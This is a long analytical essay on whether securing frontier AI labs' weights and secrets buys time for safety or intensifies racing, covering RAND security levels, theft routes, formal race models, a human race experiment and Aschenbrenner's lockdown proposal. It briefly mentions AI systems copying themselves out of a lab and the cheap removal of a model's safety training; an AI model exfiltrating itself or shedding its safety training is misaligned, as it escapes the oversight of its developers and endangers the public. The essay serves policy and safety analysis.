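# AI lab security: does a protected lead buy time for safety or feed the race?

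## The question and the terms it needs

AI lab security means protecting AI companies' models and research from thieves, spies and saboteurs. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies or state projects able to build models at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among them. Many people who worry about advanced AI want these developers to guard their work far more tightly than they do now, and one common reason concerns racing. Developers race when they build AI faster, or with less safety work, than they would if no rival could build it first.

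Should someone who fears a reckless AI race want the leading developer's models to be hard to steal? The case for yes depends on the developer's lead, which is the number of months a rival would need to match its present capability. A careful leader can give up some of that lead to make its AI safer, by slowing down or by moving staff and computers to other work. If a rival can copy the newest model at any time, the leader has no lead to give up. The case for no is that a leader with a protected lead may simply keep racing, and that a leader nobody can copy has less reason to agree on limits with anyone.

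This question is narrower than whether security is worth having. A thief could misuse a frontier model whatever the state of the race, and the model's safety training would be little protection. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish described how his group at the nonprofit Palisade Research removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. Security may also have to stop an AI system from copying itself to computers outside the lab. Someone can want tight security for these reasons alone and still doubt that it makes a race safer.

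### Weights, secrets and chips

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model if they have the necessary chips. A trillion weights fill a few terabytes, so a thief who gets into the developer's network still has to move a lot of data out unnoticed. The thief may get in through an unpatched software flaw, an employee's password, a bribed technician, a tampered part from a supplier, or a physical break-in.

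Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training and running models that let a developer get more from the same computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, found them much harder to protect than weights. These secrets are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable could be explained in a short conversation. A spy can photograph a screen, get an engineer talking at a party, or hire someone who has just left. The RAND team listed 44 methods of attack, most of which also threaten weights, but the experts it consulted worried most about those that exploit people. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on lab security, recalled in the talk *Security* that an engineer had taken more than 500 documents on chip design from Google. A rival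 can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to gain some of that model's abilities without obtaining its weights or secrets.

A thief needs chips to use either stolen weights or a stolen training method. Stolen weights work immediately, but the thief's hardware limits how many copies can run and how fast. A stolen training method produces nothing until someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers trains a model with it. But the method stays valuable longer, because it can improve every later model, while the stolen weights are a single model that goes out of date.

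Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. They put growth in the computing power used for frontier training runs at about fivefold a year. At those rates, a rival that stole a year's improvements in methods, and could use them, would gain about as much as it would from eight months' growth in the computing power it uses for training.

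### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues) provides the usual measure of AI lab security. It sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and defines a matching security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should withstand the matching class of attacker.

| Level | Resources behind the attack | Example attacker |
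|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who tries the same trick on thousands of targets |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A lone criminal hacker looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with few resources but good access | Lapsus$, the criminal group that robbed the chip company Nvidia in 2022 |
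| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's full help | The states behind Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment |

The definitions offer less assurance as the levels rise. An SL3 system "can likely" stop its class of attacker, while an SL5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5. This difference matters a good deal in a race between countries because the leading cyber powers can mount SL4-sized operations more than a hundred times a year. SL4 therefore protects a developer that is one target among many, but a developer whose model a rival government wants above almost anything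 else needs SL5.

A developer can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the scale to algorithmic secrets, give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 but its secrets only at level 2.

### Where frontier developers stand in late 2026

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a *Financial Times* report of December 4 that put both companies at or just below SL3 for protecting their weights. That level is enough to keep out most criminals but not a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This casts fair doubt on the exact grade but little on the general picture, since Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 had already said that its safeguards don't cover sophisticated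 insiders or states using chains of unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer meets that bar.

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from earlier in 2026, puts frontier companies in general at the same level and lists some lapses at Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, the company leaked details of an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, through a misconfigured publishing system, and accidentally exposed the source code of its coding tool. An unauthorized group then used a contractor's access to reach the model itself on the day of its limited release. Being able to use a model is much less valuable to an attacker than having its weights, but these were ordinary mistakes that an attacker could exploit without the capabilities of a foreign intelligence service.

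AI companies have made progress on security. Anthropic now lets only approved programs run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how much data can flow out, although it does this in the network and SL4 requires it in the hardware. AI companies also hire from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Still, Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, and Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. If these informal estimates are roughly right, nearly three years of effort have raised most developers' security by less than one level.

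### What SL5 would cost

In his 2025 proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of the original scale, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He estimated that purpose-built data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. Ladish guessed that a developer would spend about a third of its own budget on security, but said he had no precise estimate.

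Time is a harder constraint, because nobody can add shielded buildings and vetted staff quickly. RAND's 2024 work suggested that some of the necessary research could take five years. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, estimates that even an expensive crash effort would take a couple of years. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, is aiming for 2028 and is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers, according to a staff profile at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Its goal is to make it possible to switch SL5 on when a developer or government decides it is time.

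Strong security could also slow research. For the most sensitive secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' version of level 5 rules out remote work, restricts travel, houses some staff on site and forbids anyone to work in more than one of the top compartments. That last rule could seriously hamper AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several projects. Thiergart thinks the compartments usual in secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be workable. The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified the burden of strong security, but they did not much dispute the need for such security or how heavy the burden would be.

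Security measures that slow a developer's research can use up the lead they protect. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and new security rules slow its research by a fifth, while its rivals continue at full speed. After a year it has lost 2.4 months of its lead, and none of that time went into safety work. The numbers are invented, but any slowdown that rivals do not share shrinks the lead in the same way. The rules may still be worthwhile if the alternative is losing all six months at once to theft.

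It also explains why developers do not adopt SL5 on their own. Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or corrupts its models, and that a company that invests in security while others don't falls behind them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared security rules in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and concluded that voluntary measures would probably leave AI companies unevenly protected. Government standards could be the strictest option, but also the most costly to the industry. AI Lab Watch also thinks developers would have to adopt strong security together.

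### Can anyone keep a state out?

Some people think that no AI company can keep out a sophisticated state, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, half-jokingly calls them "security doomers" in his 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He disagrees with them, but first sets out their case at some length.

An attacker has many ways in and needs only one of them to work. States will spend heavily for a single success. Stuxnet reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and it reached a heavily protected Iranian plant. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. Ladish also cites the F-35 fighter, whose plans China obtained by breaking into the less careful contractors first and working inward. Frontier AI depends on a similarly complex network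 of suppliers, its code changes constantly, and many of its best engineers are foreign citizens who could not get a clearance. The companies are also only months apart, so one that halved its speed for the sake of security, or drove its researchers to a competitor, would soon fall behind the frontier.

Brundage accepts most of this, but he would concentrate on protecting the weights of the most capable models. He expects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people carry them in their heads and can pass them on in a sentence. Weights are easier to protect because the files are so large. If the only cables out of a data center could carry ten gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte file would need 200 days to leave, and guards would have that long to notice. Almost nobody needs the file itself, including the developer's own researchers, because they can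 send the model questions and get answers back. So a developer could let that traffic through, block everything else, and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. The algorithmic secrets that do leak are useful only to someone with computing hardware, which governments can control more easily than ideas. Governments could also pay for much of the research, so that no single company has to.

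Brundage points to the precedents of nuclear weapons, which armed states have kept usable and safe from theft, and of the private keys that secure internet traffic depends on. The keys are not a very close match, because a key is tiny and can stay in a vault most of the time, whereas a popular model's weights have to sit on many chips that serve customers all day. The limit on outgoing data is the better argument, provided that an intruder cannot switch it off, which is why RAND wants it in hardware at SL4. But no developer has yet shown that the whole arrangement can withstand an attack by one of the most capable states. Brundage sets a modest standard for success, which is that stealing the weights should cost far more than training a comparable model.

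The doubters are right that a developer that guards only its weights doesn't protect whatever part of its lead comes from better methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more hopeful than Brundage about keeping secrets. They think that dividing secrets up so that no employee knows everything would considerably reduce leaks. This, too, would slow research.

### The argument for security as a chain

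According to AI Lab Watch, a developer cannot put much effort into safety without losing the race if others can immediately steal the AI systems that speed up AI research. This is the core of the argument that security makes a race safer. The full argument has six steps, all of which must be true.

1. Security preserves the lead.
2. The leader is careful.
3. The leader knows how large its lead is.
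4. The leader spends the lead on safety.
5. The time bought lowers the risk.
6. Rivals do not respond in a way that cancels the gain.

Link 1 covers only what a thief could have taken. A rival can still discover the same methods independently or buy more chips. The link would matter most once automated AI research arrives, meaning AI systems that do much of the work of building the next AI systems. AI Lab Watch estimates that systems that made every employee ten times faster would speed up progress about threefold, because computing power would still limit the work. In six months, a leader with such systems would make the progress that used to take eighteen, while a rival without them would make only six months' worth. If the rival stole the systems at the start and had the chips to use them as fully, this additional gap would not open.

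Strong security doesn't make a lab careful, so link 2 depends on which lab is in front. Ladish argues that a government or company under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to follow the victim's safety plans once it has the model. That is a reason to prefer the leader to the thief, but the leader can be the better of the two and still be reckless.

Link 3 gets less attention than it deserves. A developer knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at everyone else's. If it thinks its lead is nine months when it is three, it may slow down and lose the lead. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will race for no reason. When every developer improves its security, guessing gets harder because each hides its progress from the others.

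Link 4 is the leader's choice to use some of its lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 call to lock down the American labs, for instance, depends on the leader making that choice when the time comes. Link 5 is whether the extra months improve safety. They do if safety researchers have problems they can solve with more time, but they help less if the useful work can begin only when the next, more dangerous model exists. Link 6 is how rivals react. If they see a well-protected leader pulling away, they might spend more on catching up, cut their own safety work, or try sabotage.

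The whole argument can be doubtful even when each link looks likely. If the six links were independent and each had a four-in-five chance of holding, all six would hold about one time in four. The real links are not independent, and most can hold in part. For example, a leader might keep half its lead and spend a third of that on safety. Even so, anyone convinced by the argument should be able to say why each link is likely, and security engineering can supply that reason only for link 1.

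### Two objections

Critics of the argument often grant link 1 but dispute later links. Some object to link 4, arguing that the leader will use its lead to keep racing. Every month of advantage also brings money, customers and, for a government, power, and the people who built the lead probably did so because they wanted to win. Critics who think competition tends to put the least cautious developer in front also dispute link 2.

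The other objection concerns agreements between rivals. Under mutual vulnerability, each side can steal from or sabotage the other, so neither can count on keeping an advantage and both have some reason to accept common limits. Once the leader is secure, it has less to fear from going on alone and less to gain from a deal. Its rivals can see that, and may decide that their only choice is to race harder or to strike before the gap grows. The objection therefore challenges link 6. It also bears on link 5, because a leader acting alone can slow down only while its lead lasts, and an agreement it no longer feels it needs might have let it slow down for years.

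## A mathematical race model: what a lead and secrecy do to safety

Most formal work on AI races builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The model shows exactly how much a lead can improve safety. It also suggests, less intuitively, that rivals can be more dangerous when they know more about each other.

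### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and methods. Each also chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. What happens next depends only on the winner's safety level. The AI works as intended with probability s, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that ruins every team.

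A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In this model, a lead is a fraction of the delay that complete safety would cause a developer. If that delay is ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months.

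### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by D and chooses safety s. The second team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e) × s to it, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or it can cut its own precautions until it overtakes. It starts D behind, so it has to set its safety just below s − D, and winning is then worth about s − D. Accepting defeat is at least as good if

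s − D ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If e = 0.8, each team thinks a rival's success is nearly as bad as a disaster. A lead of 0.2 then allows the leader a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 allows 0.5, and complete safety requires a lead of 0.8. If a leader with a lead of 0.2 chose 0.5, its rival would do better by overtaking. Losing would be worth 0.1 to the rival (0.2 × 0.5), while dropping its own safety to just under 0.3 would win the race and be worth almost 0.3. If the leader chooses 0.25, both options are worth 0.05, so the rival has no reason to overtake.

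If a thief copies everything that put the leader ahead, D and the leader's safety both fall to zero, and disaster is certain. The result is this extreme because the higher score always wins. When the teams are equal, the slightest cut in precautions decides the race, so each team answers the other's cuts until neither has any precautions left. A smaller theft does harm too, since halving a lead that is below e also halves the leader's safety.

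The formula also implies a limit on what security can achieve, because D is the distance to the nearest rival, whoever that is. Suppose an American developer is 0.1 ahead of another American company and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one. Even with perfect protection against Chinese spies, it can reach a safety level of only 0.125, because the other American company is its nearest rival. That is only slightly better than the level of zero that would result if the Chinese company caught up.

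Lower enmity allows more safety, as a longer lead does. With e at 0.4 instead of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows safety of 0.5 instead of 0.25. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. If each developer pledges half and regards the money going to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity drops from 0.8 to 0.5 by the paper's formula. A lead of 0.2 then allows safety of 0.4 instead of 0.25, with no change in anyone's security.

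The leader in the model has no use for its lead except safety, so the results don't show that a real leader would use its lead that way. The modeled leader gains no more from winning by a wide margin than from winning narrowly, and it loses everything in a disaster. The model therefore assumes links 2 and 4 of the argument for security (that the leader is careful, and that it uses the lead for safety), and a critic could dispute both while accepting all of the mathematics.

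### What the teams know about each other

Strong security protects a developer's progress and also hides it. Armstrong and colleagues model the effect of hiding it by comparing three settings: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability affect the result more than cutting corners on safety does.

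The table gives their formulas for the winner's safety, where n is the number of teams and no value can exceed 1. The percentages come from these formulas with e = 0.8 and μ = 2, and are averages over all possible draws.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 27% | 60% |
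| Everyone's capability | D/e | 35% | 60% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing sees itself as one of n equal contenders. With two teams, cutting safety by 0.1 raises a team's chance of winning by about 0.05, and each extra win is worth at most 0.8 more than losing, so the expected gain is at most 0.04. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the extra 0.1 of risk in those cases lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. Since that loss is larger than the gain, the team keeps its precautions.

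A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. The winner is weak only if every team is weak, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. When teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, and two strong teams can easily be close. For example, if two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.85 and each knows only its own, both choose complete safety. If each also knows the other's, the leader sees that it is only 0.05 ahead and cuts its safety to about 0.06.

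Knowing a rival's capability can also make a leader more cautious. A leader with capability 0.9 whose rival is at 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it knows only its own capability, and complete safety if it also knows the rival's. Which effect is larger depends on the model's parameters. With μ = 1 instead of 2, two teams are slightly safer when everyone's capability is public (a 59% chance of disaster) than when each knows only its own (63%).

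This complicates link 3 (the leader knows how large its lead is), because a leader that sees a rival close behind may drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend secrecy in every case, partly because it can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### The number of teams

Adding teams raises the danger in two of the three settings. When capabilities are public, this happens because the average gap between the top two teams narrows. That gap is μ/(n + 1), so with μ = 2 it shrinks from 0.67 to 0.33 as the field grows from two teams to five. In the third setting, where teams know only their own capability, extra teams reduce the risk if μ is large enough, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. With μ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 1% to 0.2%.

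Theft can put a team near the front that could not have got there alone, which is another reason for security in most versions of the model. Armstrong and colleagues also favor encouraging teams to merge, though the practical effects of having fewer developers are a separate question.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result from a different starting point. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes a disaster more likely once AGI arrives. When the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

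### When luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score is certain to win. Real research is less predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a two-state version of the model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keeping the rest the same. They use a number, m, to measure how decisive a race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77% of the time at m = 6 and about 98% at m = 20.

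The D/e rule still holds in the limiting case where luck disappears. In that limit, the second state's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, so a longer lead makes both states more careful. Higher enmity still never makes anyone safer, and knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

The result about public knowledge depends on how much luck affects the race. In a simulation with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. When m is lower, luck matters more, and a leader that sees a rival close behind gains less by cutting corners because doing so may not change who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most early in a technology's development and least in the final stages. If they are right, openness would be safer at first and secrecy later. Frontier AI looks closer to the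 later stage, since developers mostly improve on a previous model with more chips and better methods, but nobody has measured how much luck affects this race.

There are historical examples of both effects. Secrecy worsened the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Public information set off the space race, because the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that a rival was just ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

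In one extension of the race model, the loser's precautions also affect the risk. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. This extension is particularly relevant to stolen models, because a thief that runs one adds a danger of its own, whoever is ahead.

### Rivals who fall behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the trailing side more options. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. At each step, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The state that is behind therefore has some chance of winning before the leader is ready.

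The trailing rival waits when the rivals are only moderately hostile or when it is too weak to have much hope of winning. The danger then rises if it catches up, as in the 2013 model. But a hostile rival with a reasonable chance of winning will deploy a system it does not yet understand well. The leader may then hurry too, to finish the race before the rival causes a disaster. In this case the danger falls if the rival catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a system it understands better.

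Theft could therefore make some races safer, but that does not make it a good policy. Stafford and colleagues think that reducing enmity may do more good than adjusting the gap. Their model also gives a reason to protect the lead, because the risk is often lowest when the rival is too far behind to try to catch up. A defender should worry most about security that stops only some thefts, since it may leave a hostile rival close enough to gamble on catching up. On the other hand, a leader that expects to lose its secrets has a reason to take greater risks while it still has the advantage.

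The same model gives a reason to doubt link 5, the claim that extra time lowers the risk. In one example with low enmity, neither state deploys its most powerful version if each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, but both always deploy it if the chance is below about 17%. Safety research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall. Time spent on safety reliably helps only if it makes the technology safe enough to outweigh the states' greater willingness to use it.

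*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds a split between a careful leader and a reckless rival. It models two states that each choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe, both race. With a wider gap, under some conditions, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the other state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause, whatever the gap.

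People may not behave like this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 to the other's 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

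The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the game. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Cutting corners was tempting because, in a nine-round game with a 60% maximum, a single Unsafe choice against an opponent who always played Safe would win the whole prize instead of half, with a 7% risk of losing it.

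Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs, after excluding people who dropped out or failed a comprehension test. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% at both 60% and 90%. Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and players who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

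The best predictor was the opponent's last move. Players who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead, so those who were behind took more risks. This was barely significant in an analysis that allowed for first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant in one that did not (p = 0.113). The pattern disappeared or reversed when the player had just chosen Unsafe, and it did not appear in a simpler analysis that averaged over all situations. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), had frontier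 language models play the same game and found their strategies more extreme than people's.

A secured lead may therefore make the leader safer and its rivals less safe. The claim about rivals rests more on the models than on the experiment, where the risk also fell only on the winner and the stakes were a few pounds. A rival's recklessness matters most when that rival has a real chance of finishing first or could cause a disaster even if it loses. The experiment better supports the idea that rivals copy each other's risks, which could help a careful leader if its rivals can see its precautions.

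### What the original model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability before the race starts, so a team that sees a rival ahead can cut its precautions but cannot hire more researchers or buy more chips. They also fix the number of teams, so a leader's success cannot draw in new competitors or lead existing ones to quit. The model therefore mostly omits link 6, how rivals respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out the same choices, and note that most states have never started a nuclear weapons program.

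The teams also choose only once, so nobody can reward restraint or punish a rival for breaking a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed rate. Danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, self-interest can lead them to pace, which means deliberately slowing down so that safety research can keep up. Under pacing, the firm behind runs at full speed, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what safety research supports and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable.

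In this model, only the more capable firm creates risk, so the rival's haste does no harm until the rival catches up. A longer lead therefore allows a longer pause. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a leader that is six months ahead can pause for six months while safety research covers three months' worth of full-speed development. But pacing does not depend on a protected lead, because firms that are level can also pause together if they are not already too far beyond what safety research supports.

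Secrecy makes this restraint harder. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking the pause more attractive. In the 2013 model, secrecy often helps because it keeps a leader from seeing a close rival and panicking. But when firms choose repeatedly, they also need to see what their rivals are doing to know whether they are still showing restraint.

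States that deal with each other repeatedly can also strike bargains. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind stays out of a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is high, the pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two states. A leader whose discoveries are easy to steal would presumably have less to offer.

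The most important omission for lab security is theft. Armstrong and colleagues treat the gap as given, so their model cannot show how much of it security would preserve. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage for later work, but cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a more pessimistic argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects key ideas to leak even with security like that of Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. On his argument, rivals would stay close behind, and developers who put off safety work until the end would have very little time for it.

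We can add a simple theft to the 2013 model by hand. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.4 and safety of 0.5, with enmity at 0.8, and a thief draws level without the leader noticing. The thief can win by setting its own safety just below 0.5, so the chance of disaster hardly changes, although a different team wins. If the leader finds out, and both know that they are level, both drop all precautions and disaster is certain. The damage therefore comes from the leader's reaction, assuming that the thief fears a disaster as much as the leader does. If Ladish is right that a government desperate enough to steal a model is unlikely to follow the victim's safety plans, a theft that nobody notices could be very dangerous too.

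## Two proposals for spending a protected lead: Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt

In the race models, a leader automatically uses its lead to improve safety. A real developer would have to decide when to slow down, for how long, and what to do with the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Greenblatt have proposed answers. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He left the company in April 2024 and later founded an AI investment fund, according to a course page from Aalborg University. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get safe work out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

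Aschenbrenner wants the United States to protect a lead of a year or two over China, so that it can give up perhaps six months of that lead. Greenblatt asks how much governments and companies would be willing to do about the risk, and which plan would be best at each level of willingness.

### Why lock down the secrets first?

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that treated AGI by about 2027 as a real possibility. He argued that China could steal it, because American AI companies had roughly the security of an ordinary startup. He thought that both model weights and secret research methods needed protection from states, but that the methods needed it years earlier. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, one of the best models of the time, would have done China little good. The weights would matter once a model could automate AI research. Nobody had trained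 such a model yet, but companies were already inventing the methods for building it.

He estimated that having these methods would be like having 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold. His estimate assumes that better methods bring a roughly threefold gain each year, about the same as RAND reports. At that rate, two years of secrets are worth a tenfold increase in computing power, and four years a hundredfold increase.

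RAND reports that the computing power used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year. A rival whose computing power grew at that rate would need about 17 months to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in methods and 34 months for a hundredfold one. The secrets alone could therefore account for the one-to-two-year lead Aschenbrenner hopes for, if the rival discovers little by itself in the meantime.

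Aschenbrenner also expected developers to run short of text to train on, after which bigger models of the same kind would stop improving. Companies were working on ways around this, such as training models by trial and error or on data produced by other models. Without these methods, a country could not get past this limit, however many chips it had. If China stole them, it might win the race, because it can build power plants and data centers faster than the United States. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he notes that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

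Some people doubt that stolen methods are much use without the practical experience of the engineers who developed them. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese companies have already shown that they can run large training projects. He argues that they would lack the recipe, which someone could explain in an hour-long call.

Aschenbrenner warned that the companies had 12 to 24 months before the key methods leaked irreversibly. That period ended in June 2026. In December 2026, the security reviews still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If he was right about the danger, the most important methods of those two years have probably leaked. A lockdown now would protect only later discoveries, but these could be just as valuable if methods keep improving at the same rate.

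### What the lockdown would involve

Aschenbrenner would start with measures companies could take on their own, such as copying the practices of secretive trading firms. People in that business told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. He guessed that thousands of people at AI companies had access to the most important methods, but that only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. A company could vet and monitor this smaller group closely.

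Over the following couple of years, as Chinese spying intensified, the government would have to help. Data centers would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. This would apply to data centers that serve customers as well as those that train models, since a thief can copy the weights from either. Researchers would work in secure rooms like those governments use for classified material, and several people would have to approve running any code. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash program by the companies, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if that were its top priority. Reducing the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project.

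Aschenbrenner answers the objection that his security measures would slow research too much by supposing a 10% slowdown. A single company might lose out by accepting it, but the country would gain if every company did, because a lead that grows at 90% of full speed is better than one that China steals. A country two years ahead could accept a 30% slowdown for a few years, since it would lose 3.6 months of its lead each year. Nobody has measured how much his full list of measures would slow research, and the list includes the strict compartments that Thiergart considers unworkable.

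Aschenbrenner's main historical example is from the Second World War. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite looked promising for controlling a nuclear chain reaction, and colleagues persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist then ruled graphite out because of a faulty measurement. With no published result to correct the error, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. If he is right, the case is good evidence that secrecy can preserve a lead, but not that anyone will spend the lead on caution. The Americans tested their bomb two months after Germany surrendered, though they were still at war with Japan.

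### How much of the lead would Aschenbrenner spend?

He wants the United States to be able to "cash in" parts of its lead. For example, it might delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when automated AI research makes AI improve very quickly. Or it might move a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In a footnote, he adds that spare time would also let the country build defenses against newly invented weapons and let its leaders think before making decisions.

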